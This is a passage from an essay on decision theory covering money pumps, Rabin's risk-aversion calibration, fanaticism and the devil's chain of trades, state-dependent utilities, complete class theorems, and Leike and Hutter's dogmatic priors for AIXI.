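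Defenders of the axioms often argue that people who violate them can lose money for nothing. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, begins with a story set in 1955. A dean offers a candidate a full professorship at $5,000 a year. The candidate prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays much more. But the candidate prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, because it has more prestige for slightly less money. For the same reason, the candidate prefers the full professorship to the associate one. The dean charges $20 for each switch. After three switches, the candidate has the original contract back and is $60 poorer.

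A candidate who knew what was coming would stop earlier. Suppose the dean plans only those three switches. The candidate can see that the third would lead back to the full professorship with money missing, and would rather keep the assistant professorship than end up there. So the candidate makes the first switch and refuses the second. *Money Pump with Foresight* describes a scheme that works even on people who think ahead, because the dealer keeps repeating offers that they refuse. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, found a neater one. The candidate starts with the full professorship, and knows in advance that the dean will make these offers in order:

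| Offer | If the candidate accepts | If the candidate refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | full professorship, minus $20 | second offer |
| Second | associate professorship | third offer |
| Third | assistant professorship | full professorship, nothing paid |

We work backwards from the third offer, where the candidate would take the assistant professorship over the full one. The second offer is therefore really a choice between the associate and the assistant professorship, and the candidate would take the associate one. The first is then really a choice between the full professorship minus $20 and the associate professorship. The candidate prefers the full professorship by more than $20, so pays. The candidate could have kept the same contract for free by refusing all three offers.

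The money-pump argument doesn't require such deans to exist, because Gustafsson assumes that whether your preferences are rational can't depend on whether you happen to meet someone who exploits them. *Money Pump with Foresight* questions whether exploitability proves irrationality. But cyclic preferences have a simpler problem that doesn't involve money. If the dean offers all three contracts at once, the candidate prefers another contract to each of them, so the preferences don't help the candidate choose. The revision experiments also found that people tend to abandon cycles once they notice them.

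Gustafsson has a similar scheme for people with Allais's or Ellsberg's preferences. Suppose Rhoda holds the sure million and, if the winning ticket is among the first eleven, a dealer will offer to swap it for a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million. She knows she would accept, so in effect she holds the gamble instead of the million. She therefore pays the dealer a small fee to withdraw the offer, though she could have kept the million for free by refusing the swap. This is Briggs's problem with a fee in place of the $100 bonus.

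A resolute Rhoda would keep her money and later refuse the swap. Gustafsson replies that if the outcomes already include everything she cares about, it is irrational for her to choose the one she likes less. If she instead changes her preferences to fit the plan, she has conceded that the old ones were defective. This is a serious reply, but it assumes that only the possibilities still open to her should affect her choice, which is close to what Rhoda rejects. She cares about the spread of a whole gamble, including the tickets that have already lost, so she may not accept that a million she might have won on ticket 50 stops mattering once that ticket has lost.

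### Remembering what you have turned down

The simplest scheme for taking money from people who find some options incomparable has two steps. Suppose a woman owns a Fabergé egg and has no preference between it and her long-lost wedding album, even if the egg comes with a dollar more or less. She swaps the egg for the album with a dealer, then swaps the album back for the egg and pays a dollar. Neither swap goes against her preferences, yet she has lost a dollar. But nothing forces her to make the second swap, so the dealer may end up with the egg and no profit.

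Gustafsson closes this gap with four offers, which the woman again knows about in advance:

1. Keep the egg and pay $1.
2. Keep the egg and pay $2.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

Accepting any offer ends the series, and refusing all four leaves her with the egg for free. She might accept or refuse the fourth offer. At the third, refusing might leave her with the album and a dollar less, and couldn't leave her with anything she prefers to the album, so, being cautious, she accepts it. At the second, she has no preference between accepting, which gives her the egg minus $2, and refusing, which leads to the album, so she might do either. At the first, refusing might leave her with the egg minus $2 and couldn't lead to anything she prefers to the egg minus $1, so she accepts and pays the dollar.

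The philosopher Elliott Thornley answers both schemes in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). The woman can adopt a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. In the two-step scheme, she then keeps the album, because the egg minus a dollar is worse than the egg she gave up. In the longer one, she can safely refuse the first offer, because the policy stops her from paying $2 after refusing to pay $1, and from paying for the album after refusing it for free. She ends up with the egg or the album and keeps all her money. She never has to act against a preference, because the policy only decides between options that she doesn't rank.

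The policy can't help the candidate in the dean's office. Once the candidate has refused the associate professorship, they would have to refuse the assistant one too, because they like it less than the associate one. They would then keep the full professorship, even though they prefer the assistant one to it. Thornley's proof that the policy never conflicts with a person's preferences assumes that those preferences contain no cycles, so it doesn't cover this case.

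Gustafsson would object that the woman's policy honours a sunk cost. Once the egg is gone, it shouldn't matter that she had it. But people usually warn against honouring sunk costs because it leads us to choose something worse than we could have. Here she has no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar, and remembering what she gave up doesn't leave her worse off. Thornley adds that if we are designing software, we only need to know that it can make a plan and keep to it, not whether the policy is rational.

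If this reply works, it also weakens Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for transitivity, continuity and independence in its full strength, which all assume completeness. *There are no coherence theorems* concludes that no money-pump argument for any of the axioms succeeds. That conclusion is too strong for Allais's and Ellsberg's preferences, because the scheme against them doesn't rely on completeness.

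No true money pump argument supports continuity. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, explains that the closest argument involves a person who will always pay a penny to avoid some awful outcome, whether its chance is 10%, 0.1% or far smaller. That may be unwise, but the person gets a little safety for the penny.

Bales nevertheless suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds for predicting how an advanced AI system will behave. This view has some merit. After the woman has swapped her egg for the album and refused to swap back for a dollar, she has acted like someone who values the album at least as much as the egg, and a utility function can fit everything she has done. But suppose her sister has the same preferences and starts with the album. The sister may swap it for the egg and pay a dollar, since she has turned down nothing better. A function that fits both sisters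 must rate the album at least as high as the egg, and the egg minus a dollar at least as high as the album. It must therefore rate the egg minus a dollar at least as high as the egg, which neither sister does.

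## Small bets and tiny chances of enormous outcomes

Allais's choices conflict with expected utility within a single pair of problems. Other judgements easily fit a utility function one at a time, and conflict with it only when someone makes the same judgement at every level of wealth or for every size of prize. Each repetition rules out more utility functions, until all that remain require a choice hardly anyone would accept.

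### Refusing to risk $100 for $110

Many people would refuse a coin toss that costs them $100 on tails and pays them $110 on heads. The standard explanation, from Bernoulli, is that each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, points out an absurd consequence. Suppose a woman maximises expected utility, her utility depends on her total wealth, each extra dollar is worth less to her than the last, and she would refuse this bet however rich or poor she was. She must then also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, even a trillion dollars.

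Let *W* be her wealth. Refusing the bet means that

$$U(W+110)-U(W)\le U(W)-U(W-100).$$

The $110 she might gain is worth no more to her than the $100 she might lose, so the average dollar of the gain is worth at most 10/11 as much as the average dollar of the loss. The last dollar of the gain is worth less than the average dollar of the gain, and the first dollar above *W* − 100 is worth more than the average dollar of the loss. A dollar at *W* + 110 is therefore worth at most 10/11 as much as a dollar at *W* − 100, which is $210 lower. Because she would refuse the bet at every level of wealth, the value of a dollar falls by at least this factor over every $210. If she were $21,000 richer, an extra dollar would be worth less than a 13,000th of what it is worth now.

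Values that shrink this fast have a finite total. All the dollars she could ever win are together worth no more to her than

$$210\left(1+\tfrac{10}{11}+\left(\tfrac{10}{11}\right)^2+\cdots\right)=2{,}310$$

dollars at their present value. In the other direction, each $210 she loses makes the next dollar at least 1.1 times as precious, and a loss of $1,640 already costs her more than 2,310 present dollars.

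To get down to $1,000, we have to count in larger pieces. Let *r* be the value to her of the last $100 she owns. The first $110 she could gain is worth at most *r*, and each further $110 is worth at most 10/11 of the $110 before it, so all possible gains together are worth at most 11*r*. On the way down, any $100 is worth at least 1.1 times the $100 that lies $200 above it. Losing $1,000 therefore costs her at least

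$$2r\,(1+1.1+1.21+1.331+1.4641)\approx 12.2\,r,$$

which is more than any prize can make up for.

The result doesn't depend on her refusing the bet at every level of wealth. Rabin calculates that someone with $340,000 who would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever they had less than $350,000 must also refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670.

He also discusses a case from the economist Paul Samuelson, whose colleague would not risk $100 to win $200 on one coin toss. If the colleague would refuse that bet at any wealth he might reach along the way, he should also refuse a package of 100 such tosses. He would rather skip the last toss whatever happened in the first 99, and the same reasoning then applies to the 99th, and so on back to the first. But the package has an expected gain of $5,000 and only a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing any money.

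I think many people should resolve this conflict by giving up their refusal of the small bet. A reader commenting on *Risk aversion does not explain people's betting behaviours*, a forum post about Rabin's result, imagines a man with $15,000 who won't risk $50 to win $55, and doubts that he would still refuse if the bet were described as an even chance of ending up with $14,950 or $15,055. People also turn down small bets because they suspect a trick or can't be bothered, and neither reason has much to do with the value of money. If people drop the refusal on reflection, an ordinary utility function fits their remaining preferences. With Bernoulli's logarithm, for example, anyone who has more than $1,100 should accept an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110.

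### Valuing gains and losses instead of wealth

Rabin favours a different explanation: people care about changes in their wealth and dislike losses more than they like gains. Suppose a man gives each dollar lost two and a half times the weight of a dollar gained. He will refuse a coin toss that could lose him $100 or win him $110, because losing $100 matters as much to him as gaining $250. But he will risk $1,000 on a toss that could win him anything above $2,500, and he will accept Samuelson's 100 tosses as a package.

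Someone who judges bets by their gains and losses may still be an expected-utility maximiser. Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, reports a reply to Rabin by the economists James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj, who say that Rabin's problem affects the expected utility of wealth but not of income. They are right that gains and losses can serve as outcomes if an outcome is whatever we apply the utility function to.

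This has a drawback, however. Suppose we give the man $100 and then offer him the bet. He refuses and keeps the $100. Suppose we instead offer him a choice between $100 for sure and a coin toss for $210 or nothing. He sees only gains, so he takes the toss, which has an average payoff of $105. Both offers lead to the same amounts of money with the same probabilities. To defend both choices on reflection, he has to say that losing $100 he has just received is really worse than never getting it. Some people may believe this, but I suspect many would treat the difference as an accident of presentation and change one of the choices.

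Replacing the rule for averaging utilities may not help much either. Rhoda, who gives less weight to improvements she is not sure to get, can refuse the small bet and accept large ones, but mostly when she considers the bet on its own. If she considers it together with much bigger risks she already faces, such as an uncertain salary, the bet barely changes her overall risk and she will usually accept it. Safra and Segal (2008) show in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* that arguments similar to Rabin's also apply to general theories other than expected utility.

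### A thousand good trades

The woman who always refuses the small bet has a *bounded* utility function, meaning that there is an upper limit on how much utility any outcome can have. Her limit is absurdly low, since no fortune can make up for losing $1,000. But having no limit also causes problems.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten times as many years but has a small chance of not working. Then he makes a similar offer again, and again. In their version the chance of success falls by 0.1% each time. Here is what happens if it falls by 1%:

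| Trades accepted | Chance that the ticket works | Years of happy life if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 10 billion |
| 100 | 0.37 | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ |

Each trade looks excellent on its own, but anyone who accepts all 1,000 has swapped a guaranteed year of life for about a 1 in 23,000 chance of an enormous outcome.

If utility is the number of years, each trade multiplies expected utility by 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, so the maximiser accepts them all. This utility function is *unbounded*, which means that however good an outcome is, some other outcome is a hundred times better.

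Now suppose that the utility of *x* years is *x*/(*x* + 50), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. The maximiser accepts four trades, which gives a 96% chance of 10,000 years. The utility of 10,000 years is already 0.995. The fifth trade would multiply the chance of success by 0.99, and even a prize with a utility of 1 couldn't make up for that. So the maximiser refuses the fifth trade, however many years it offers.

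Beckstead and Thomas prove that this is not just a problem for these two functions. Any theory that compares uncertain prospects must have at least one of three properties:

- **Recklessness.** For any certain prize, however good, and any probability, however tiny, the theory prefers that tiny chance of some sufficiently enormous prize.
- **Timidity.** At some point, the theory won't accept a slightly lower chance of success in return for any increase in the prize, however large, and this remains true however small we make the drop in probability.
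- **Non-transitivity.** The theory sometimes ranks A above B and B above C, but does not rank A above C.

The proof uses the devil's chain, a series of tickets that each offer a slightly lower probability of a larger prize. If a theory is not timid, there is always a prize big enough to make the next small drop in probability worthwhile. A finite number of drops brings the probability as low as we like. If the theory is also transitive, it ranks the last ticket above the first, which makes it reckless.

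An expected-utility maximiser is reckless exactly when their utility is unbounded, and timid exactly when it is bounded. Rhoda can't avoid the choice by being cautious, because as long as she gives a tiny chance some positive weight, a large enough prize will make up for how small that weight is. Ignoring every outcome whose probability is below some threshold is more drastic, and it can mean ignoring even a 50% chance of ten years of happy life, because those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each of them very unlikely. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the best and worst extremes of each gamble, except to break ties. The repaired rule treats a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives that is just below the threshold as no better than a chance of creating a single life that is just above it.

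### What it costs to refuse a trade

Beckstead and Thomas show that refusing the devil at some point, though it seems sensible, commits us to refusing other deals that look even better. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. An engineer modifies it to save 10,000 when it works properly, but in 1% of the cases where the original would have worked, the new machine malfunctions and saves only 999. This seems a huge improvement. Each further change multiplies the usual number by ten and reduces the number saved in a malfunction by one. After 1,000 changes, a malfunction saves nobody, so the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of people. A timid theory implies that in some such case the final machine is no better than the first, and therefore that some step was no improvement.

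Bounded utility also produces extreme caution when the odds are ordinary. Suppose 10 billion years of happy life is extremely close to the upper limit of utility. A coin toss between 10 billion happy years and an hour of misery may then be better than a coin toss between 10⁸⁰ happy years and an hour and one second of misery, because the extra second lowers utility by more than the extra years raise it.

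*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defends "fanaticism", the view that a tiny chance of a good enough outcome can be better than a certain but modest benefit. Its main example is a choice about how to donate $2,000. The money can save one person from malaria for certain, or fund speculative physics research with a minuscule chance of eventually making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Wilkinson accepts that choosing the research seems wrong to most people, but thinks our intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. Jurors, for instance, are as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence has a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when the chance is 1 in a million.

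This is a fair point, but our feeling that the devil's later trades are excellent is not very reliable either, because nobody can picture the difference between 10¹⁰⁰ and 10¹⁰¹ years of life.

Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on distant events they cannot affect. Suppose a world with *n* billion good lives, counting everyone who ever lives, has utility *n*/(*n* + 100). We can add 10 billion good lives for certain, or take a 15% chance of adding 100 billion. If nobody has lived a good life before, the safe option adds 0.091 expected utility and the gamble adds 0.075, so the safe option is better. If 100 billion people already have, the safe option adds 0.024 and the gamble adds 0.025, so the gamble is better. We would therefore need to know how good life was in ancient Egypt before choosing, though neither option can change it.

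Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Zachary Goodsell have objected to this argument. Russell argues that its general principle, that unaffected events shouldn't matter, conflicts with fanaticism as well once gambles can have infinitely many outcomes. Wilkinson replies in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* that the premises the argument needs can still be defended. The argument seems strong to me if the utility function is meant to measure the value of the whole world. It has much less force against someone deciding about the length of their own life, who may well think that the years they have already had affect how much more they want.

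Wilkinson also argues that opponents of fanaticism must either let tiny differences in probability outweigh any difference in value, or give up "scale independence", the principle that multiplying all the prizes by the same number never changes which gamble is better. The bounded function from the devil's chain violates this principle, because it ranks an even chance of 30 years above 10 years for sure, but ranks 1,000 years for sure above an even chance of 3,000. I don't find this troubling, because it's reasonable to be more careful when you have more to lose. Christopher Bottomley and Timothy Luke Williamson also reject Wilkinson's case in *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (2025). *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes their paper as a direct rebuttal.

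### What it costs to accept them all

The best-known problem with unbounded utility is the *St Petersburg gamble*. Toss a coin until it lands heads. If that takes *n* tosses, the prize has utility 2ⁿ. The expected utility is

$$\tfrac12\cdot 2+\tfrac14\cdot 4+\tfrac18\cdot 8+\cdots = 1+1+1+\cdots,$$

which is infinite, though every possible prize is finite. A maximiser therefore values the gamble above every prize it could produce. Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless theory allows a similar gamble, provided that the theory is transitive and never prefers an option whose outcome is worse whatever happens.

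Suppose a maximiser holds a St Petersburg gamble, and we offer to reveal its result. The maximiser may then pay a small fee to swap the prize for a second, independent St Petersburg gamble. Any result is finite, so the maximiser will pay and swap. Looking therefore always leads to a new gamble minus a fee. The new gamble has the same odds as the old one, so the maximiser would have done better to keep the old one and not look. In *Infinite Prospects* (2021), Russell and Yoaav Isaacs show that people with unbounded utilities will pay to avoid information in cases like this, and that their preferences violate an extension of the sure-thing principle to infinitely many possibilities. Critics objected to the same behaviour in Rhoda. The usual guarantee that an expected-utility maximiser never avoids free information fails when expected utilities can be infinite.

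Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem for lotteries with finitely many prizes permits unbounded utility, but Peter Fishburn proved that Savage's seven postulates together rule it out. Anyone who accepts all seven is therefore committed to timidity.

Recklessness becomes stranger still if infinite prizes are possible. A reckless person prefers a tiny chance of some enormous finite prize to any certain finite prize, and presumably prefers the same tiny chance of an infinite prize even more. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants are nearly sure that infinite value is impossible. They can use their resources to build a utopia or keep looking for a way to achieve infinite value. If they are reckless, they will probably keep looking forever, becoming more and more certain that they will fail.

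It is also hard to be only slightly reckless. Suppose someone designing a utility function can't decide between a bounded candidate $u_1$ and an unbounded candidate $u_2$, and takes a weighted average of the two:

$$u=0.999999\,u_1+0.000001\,u_2.$$

The average is unbounded, because for large enough prizes the second term outgrows everything else. Beckstead and Thomas similarly conclude that people who are unsure which moral theory is right, and who maximise expected utility across theories, become reckless if they have any confidence at all in a reckless theory. A designer who wants a bounded function has to choose one, or at least cap each candidate before averaging.

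### Judgements that no theory can satisfy together

Three judgements seem right to most people who consider the devil's offers: each trade is an improvement, the thousandth and last ticket is no better than the first, and "better than" is transitive. These judgements can't all be true, because if each ticket is better than the one before, then by transitivity the last is better than the first. This argument doesn't require multiplying probabilities by utilities.

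This makes the case different from Allais's. No utility function for money fits Allais's two choices, but Rhoda's rule does, so those choices give us some reason to consider her rule. No rule, including Rhoda's, lets us keep all three judgements about the devil's tickets. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel suggests in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) that when a formal theory leads to paradox at huge values, we can put it aside. We can, but the three judgements will still conflict.

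An expected-utility maximiser can still agree with someone who gives up one of the first two judgements. It can use an unbounded utility function to match a person who would accept every trade, or a bounded one to match a person who would stop. It cannot match only a person who keeps both judgements and gives up transitivity, and no theory that ranks options from best to worst can match that person.

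Most people would probably want to stop somewhere but couldn't name the exact trade. According to a *Summary* of Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney recommends a middle position on which our preferences about such gambles are incomplete, favouring neither taking nor refusing the tiny chances. We could describe this using a set of bounded utility functions with different limits, much as we used two functions to describe the person torn between the army and the church. If someone can name the trade, their answer helps to specify their utility function. For example, someone who would accept the fourth ticket but would not swap it for the fifth, however large the prize, must give 10,000 years of happy life at least 99% of the highest utility that any number of years could have.

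## Choosing the prior

When a judgement doesn't fit, we can change the prior instead of the utility function. A walker who leaves the umbrella at home despite a 70% forecast of rain may distrust the forecaster, and a prior that allows for this removes the conflict. But no prior fits the usual choices in Ellsberg's bets, and no prior gives the highest expected utility to an act that does worse than some other act in every state. In other cases, we can adjust the prior so freely that fitting a choice proves very little.

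### When money matters more in one state

Suppose a man with a bad back may be unable to work next year. To him, $100 if he can't work is exactly as good as $200 if he can. (The sums are small, so we can treat each dollar within a state as worth the same.) Either of these explanations would account for that:

| | Probability he can't work | Utility of a dollar then | Probability he can work | Utility of a dollar then |
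|---|---|---|---|---|
| He needs money more when he can't work | 1/2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| He thinks he probably won't be able to work | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |

In the first row, a dollar adds 1/2 × 2 = 1 to expected utility if he gets it when he can't work, and 1/2 if he gets it when he can. In the second row, the amounts are 2/3 and 1/3 respectively. The ratio is two to one in both rows, so both give the same ranking of bets.

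This works for any number of states. If utility may depend on the state *s* as well as on the outcome $x_s$, we can replace the prior *P* with any other prior *Q* that gives every state a positive probability:

$$\sum_s P(s)\,U(s,x_s)=\sum_s Q(s)\left[\frac{P(s)}{Q(s)}\,U(s,x_s)\right].$$

A new utility function can make up for a change in the prior, because choices reveal only the product of probability and utility. So we can't tell from a person's choices which prior is their own.

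Savage proved that exactly one probability distribution fits a person's preferences, but his result covers only utility functions that give an outcome the same utility in every state. His postulates don't require a person to value outcomes that way. The third requires only that a person rank outcomes in the same order in every state, and the man does, since he prefers more dollars to fewer whether or not he can work.

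Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane illustrated the problem with currencies in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990). In a simplified version of their example, a dollar will buy either 100 yen or 200 yen next year, and a trader is indifferent between getting a dollar in the first case and a dollar in the second. If a dollar has the same utility in both cases, the trader must think them equally likely. But the trader is also indifferent between 100 yen in the first case and 200 yen in the second. If a yen has the same utility in both cases, the trader must think the first case twice as likely as the second, with a probability of 2/3. So the prior we infer depends on which currency we use to describe the outcomes. Listing both currencies doesn't help, because whether the trader prefers a dollar to 150 yen depends on the exchange rate, which violates Savage's third postulate.

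If a tool only has to match the man's choices, it can use either row. Both rows still lead to the same choices after new evidence. For example, a scan result that is three times as likely when he can't work triples the weight of that state in both.

The difference matters if anyone wants to use the prior by itself. Suppose the tool uses the second row, and a doctor then estimates that the man has an even chance of being able to work. If someone replaces 2/3 with 1/2 and leaves the utilities alone, the tool will treat a dollar as equally useful in both states. But the man may have agreed with the doctor all along, and he still needs money more when he can't work. If we fitted a prior and a utility function together, we can't change one and keep the other unless we know that each is right on its own.

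Carlsmith (2022), in *On expected utility, part 4*, suggests finding out what someone believes by comparing a bet on a claim with a draw from an urn, much as Savage compared an egg with coin tosses. The prize should be something the person would enjoy equally in every state. An ice cream works for a question about Mars, but not for whether the sandwich you just ate was poisoned, because you would enjoy the ice cream less if it was. Carlsmith thinks people can usually check whether a prize has this problem. They can, but they have to examine what they care about and tell us, so software that learns only from their bets can't make the same check.

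### Why a sensible policy fits some prior

Another argument for using a prior starts from policies rather than bets. A policy is *admissible* if no other policy does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. The statistician Abraham Wald proved the first *complete class theorems*, which connect admissible policies with policies that maximise expected utility under some prior.

Carlsmith illustrates the idea with a farm. You care only about apples, and you don't know whether the farm is normal or weird. On the weird farm, planting apples produces carrots and planting carrots produces apples, but fewer of them.

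| | Apples on the normal farm | Apples on the weird farm |
|---|---|---|
| Plant apples | 10 | 0 |
| Plant carrots | 0 | 5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Tossing a coin to decide what to plant gives an average of 5 apples on the normal farm and 2.5 on the weird one. That beats doing nothing on both farms, so doing nothing is inadmissible and is not the best choice under any prior. Planting apples is best under any prior that gives the normal farm a probability of at least 1/3, and planting carrots is best if the probability is at most 1/3. At exactly 1/3, both have an expected utility of 10/3, and so does any random mixture of the two.

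We can find that 1/3 by plotting each policy as a point, with its result on the normal farm as *x* and its result on the weird farm as *y*. Random mixtures fill in the lines between points, so the available policies form a solid triangle. The admissible policies lie on its outer edge, *x* + 2*y* = 10. The coefficients 1 and 2 are the weights of the two farms, and scaling them to add up to 1 gives probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. With more states, the edge becomes a surface, but the method is the same. If a policy can't be improved in one state without a loss in another, some flat surface touches the set of policies at that point, and the slope of that flat surface gives a prior.

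Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, give the conditions. If there are finitely many states, losses are finite and policies may use random choices, then:

- Every policy that maximises expected utility under a prior giving each state a positive probability is admissible.
- Every admissible policy maximises expected utility under some prior.

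The prior in the second result may have to rule out a state completely. Suppose a coin either always lands heads or always lands tails, and a forecaster is penalised by the squared error of their forecast. Forecasting a 0% chance of heads is admissible, because no other forecast does as well if the coin always lands tails. But it is the best forecast only for someone who is certain that the coin always lands tails.

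With infinitely many states, the second result can fail, but Wald showed that it still holds under strong conditions. In one version, the set of possible states is closed and bounded, the acts satisfy a similar condition, the losses and the probabilities of the data vary continuously with the state, and each prior has a unique best policy.

Even simple problems can break these conditions. Suppose we measure an unknown quantity once, with an error that follows a bell curve of variance 1, and report the measurement as our estimate. This estimate is admissible under squared error, but it isn't optimal under any prior. A prior shaped like a bell curve around zero with variance *K* gives an estimate of *K*/(*K* + 1) times the measurement, so a reading of 10 becomes 9.9 when *K* is 99. Larger values of *K* bring the estimate closer to 10 but never to it. To report exactly 10, we would need to spread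 probability evenly over an infinite line, and no ordinary probability distribution does that. Duanmu and Roy restore the connection between admissibility and priors by allowing infinitely small probabilities. Then, if no rival beats a policy by a fixed margin in every state, the policy's expected utility is infinitely close to the best possible under some prior.

### What the theorem leaves open

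The theorem takes the utility function as given, so only the prior has to be found. It also assumes that the value of a random mixture within each state is its average utility, which Rhoda would reject. On the normal farm, she would value an even chance of 10 apples at 2.5 rather than 5. So the theorem gives her no reason to maximise expected utility, because it assumes she already does so whenever the state is known.

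It also covers only the policy a person picks, not how they rank the rest. If someone places Ellsberg's two usual bets on the same draw, they win exactly $100 whatever the colour. If utility is proportional to money, that plan is admissible, and it is optimal under a prior that makes the three colours equally likely. But under that prior the plan only ties with the alternatives, whereas Ellsberg's bettors strictly prefer each of their choices.

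The prior also doesn't have to match anyone's beliefs. Carlsmith imagines someone who is 99% sure that the farm is normal and plants carrots anyway. They should expect 0.05 apples, when they could have expected 9.9, but planting carrots is still admissible because nothing else does as well on the weird farm. The theorem guarantees that some prior would justify the choice, even though the planter doesn't hold it.

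With enough possible states, almost any policy is admissible. Carlsmith's example is stabbing a pencil into your eye when you sit down at your desk. If gods in one possible world give the greatest possible reward only for doing this, no other policy does as well in that world. We can invent a similar world for any other act, so requiring only that some prior fit a person's choices may exclude nothing.

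### A prior that makes one policy look safe

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies this problem for AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 as a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It chooses actions that maximise its expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but it is a useful test case because its prior excludes so little.

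That prior is *universal*, meaning it gives a positive probability to every environment whose behaviour a program can describe. (Strictly, the program only needs to approximate the environment's probabilities from below.) A common choice gives an environment ν a weight of $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes ν, so simpler environments get more weight. But the length of a program depends on the programming language, and nobody has found a clearly right one.

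If we use a universal prior only to predict a computable sequence of zeros and ones, changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter show that this guarantee doesn't extend to agents that act. They also prove that every policy is admissible across all these environments. If two policies differ, some environment gives full reward forever after the first policy's action at the point where they first differ, and nothing forever after the second policy's action. The second policy therefore can't be at least as good everywhere.

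Their main result concerns what they call the *dogmatic prior*. It assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that there are finitely many actions and observations, and that the discount weights have a finite sum. Let π be any computable policy, let ξ be the average of all environments under any universal prior, and let ε be any positive number. Then there is another universal prior with this property:

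Whenever the agent has followed π so far and the expected future reward of continuing with π under ξ is greater than ε, π's next action is the only optimal one.

Here the future reward is a discounted average, so it also lies between 0 and 1.

To prove this, Leike and Hutter build an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π. After the first deviation, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. The new prior combines the two as

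$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

If ε is 0.01, ν has about 99% of the total weight. As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it observes, so no observation can change their relative weights. A deviation earns nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}=\frac{0.01}{1.01}\approx 0.0099.$$

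Following π is worth more than 0.01, so the agent never deviates from it. The agent would deviate only if its prospects under π became almost worthless.

The policy π can be bad. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each correct prediction of the next binary digit, and π gets only every third digit right. With a dogmatic prior for π, AIXI also gets only a third right, while random guessing would get half. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a later version of the proof. It pairs each environment with a second one that is identical as long as the agent follows π, but gives no reward once the agent deviates. The prior puts much more weight on the second environment.

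There are exceptions. An agent that cares only about its next reward predicts well under any universal prior, because the threat of losing later rewards doesn't affect its choices. Learning also works in certain environments where the agent can always recover from its mistakes, if it looks further and further ahead.

Leike and Hutter go further for an agent with a finite lifetime, showing that any policy, computable or not, is the only optimal one under some universal prior. We saw in an earlier section that a utility function defined on acts could fit any choices. Here we get much the same result by changing the prior and keeping the rewards fixed.

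One suggested requirement for a natural programming language, that there be short translations between it and some standard language, would not exclude all of these priors. When ε is 0.01, running ordinary programs in the rigged language takes only 7 extra bits. The translation in the other direction has to include a description of π, but this is short if π is something like "do nothing". We would also still have to choose the standard language.

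*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the usual remedy, making the agent explore. In *Thompson sampling*, for example, the agent occasionally picks an environment at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one. This can get it away from π. But the agent then sometimes takes actions that don't have the highest expected utility, so it is no longer strictly an expected-utility maximiser. Leike and Hutter add that thorough exploration can require an agent to try things it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

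### How a fitted prior fails on new evidence

A designer might deliberately choose a dogmatic prior because it produces the right acts today. Suppose software recommends drugs and earns a reward for each patient who recovers. Doctors approve of the standard drug, which works for 40% of patients, so the designer chooses a prior that assigns about 99% probability to disaster if the software recommends any other drug. The software and the doctors then agree on every patient. Later, the software and the doctors read reports that a new drug works for 90% of patients. The doctors switch, but the software keeps recommending the old drug. It assigns the reports the same probability whether or not recommending the new drug leads to disaster, so reading them leaves its probability of disaster at about 99%.

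The designer could have used a policy that switches drugs after good reports. But then the designer has to know in advance how the doctors would respond to every possible report, and the prior only provides a reason to follow that list of responses.

A fitted prior can also respond to evidence too readily. Suppose a farmer on Carlsmith's farm plants carrots because she promised them to a neighbour, while the tool's utility function counts only apples. The designer makes the tool agree with her by giving the weird farm a probability of 80%. Planting carrots then scores 0.8 × 5 = 4, and planting apples scores 0.2 × 10 = 2. Now a soil test that is right nine times out of ten says that the farm is normal. The tool updates to

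$$P(\text{normal}\mid\text{test})=\frac{0.2\times 0.9}{0.2\times 0.9+0.8\times 0.1}\approx 0.69,$$

so planting apples scores 6.9 and planting carrots 1.5. The tool switches to apples, but the farmer's promise has nothing to do with the soil.

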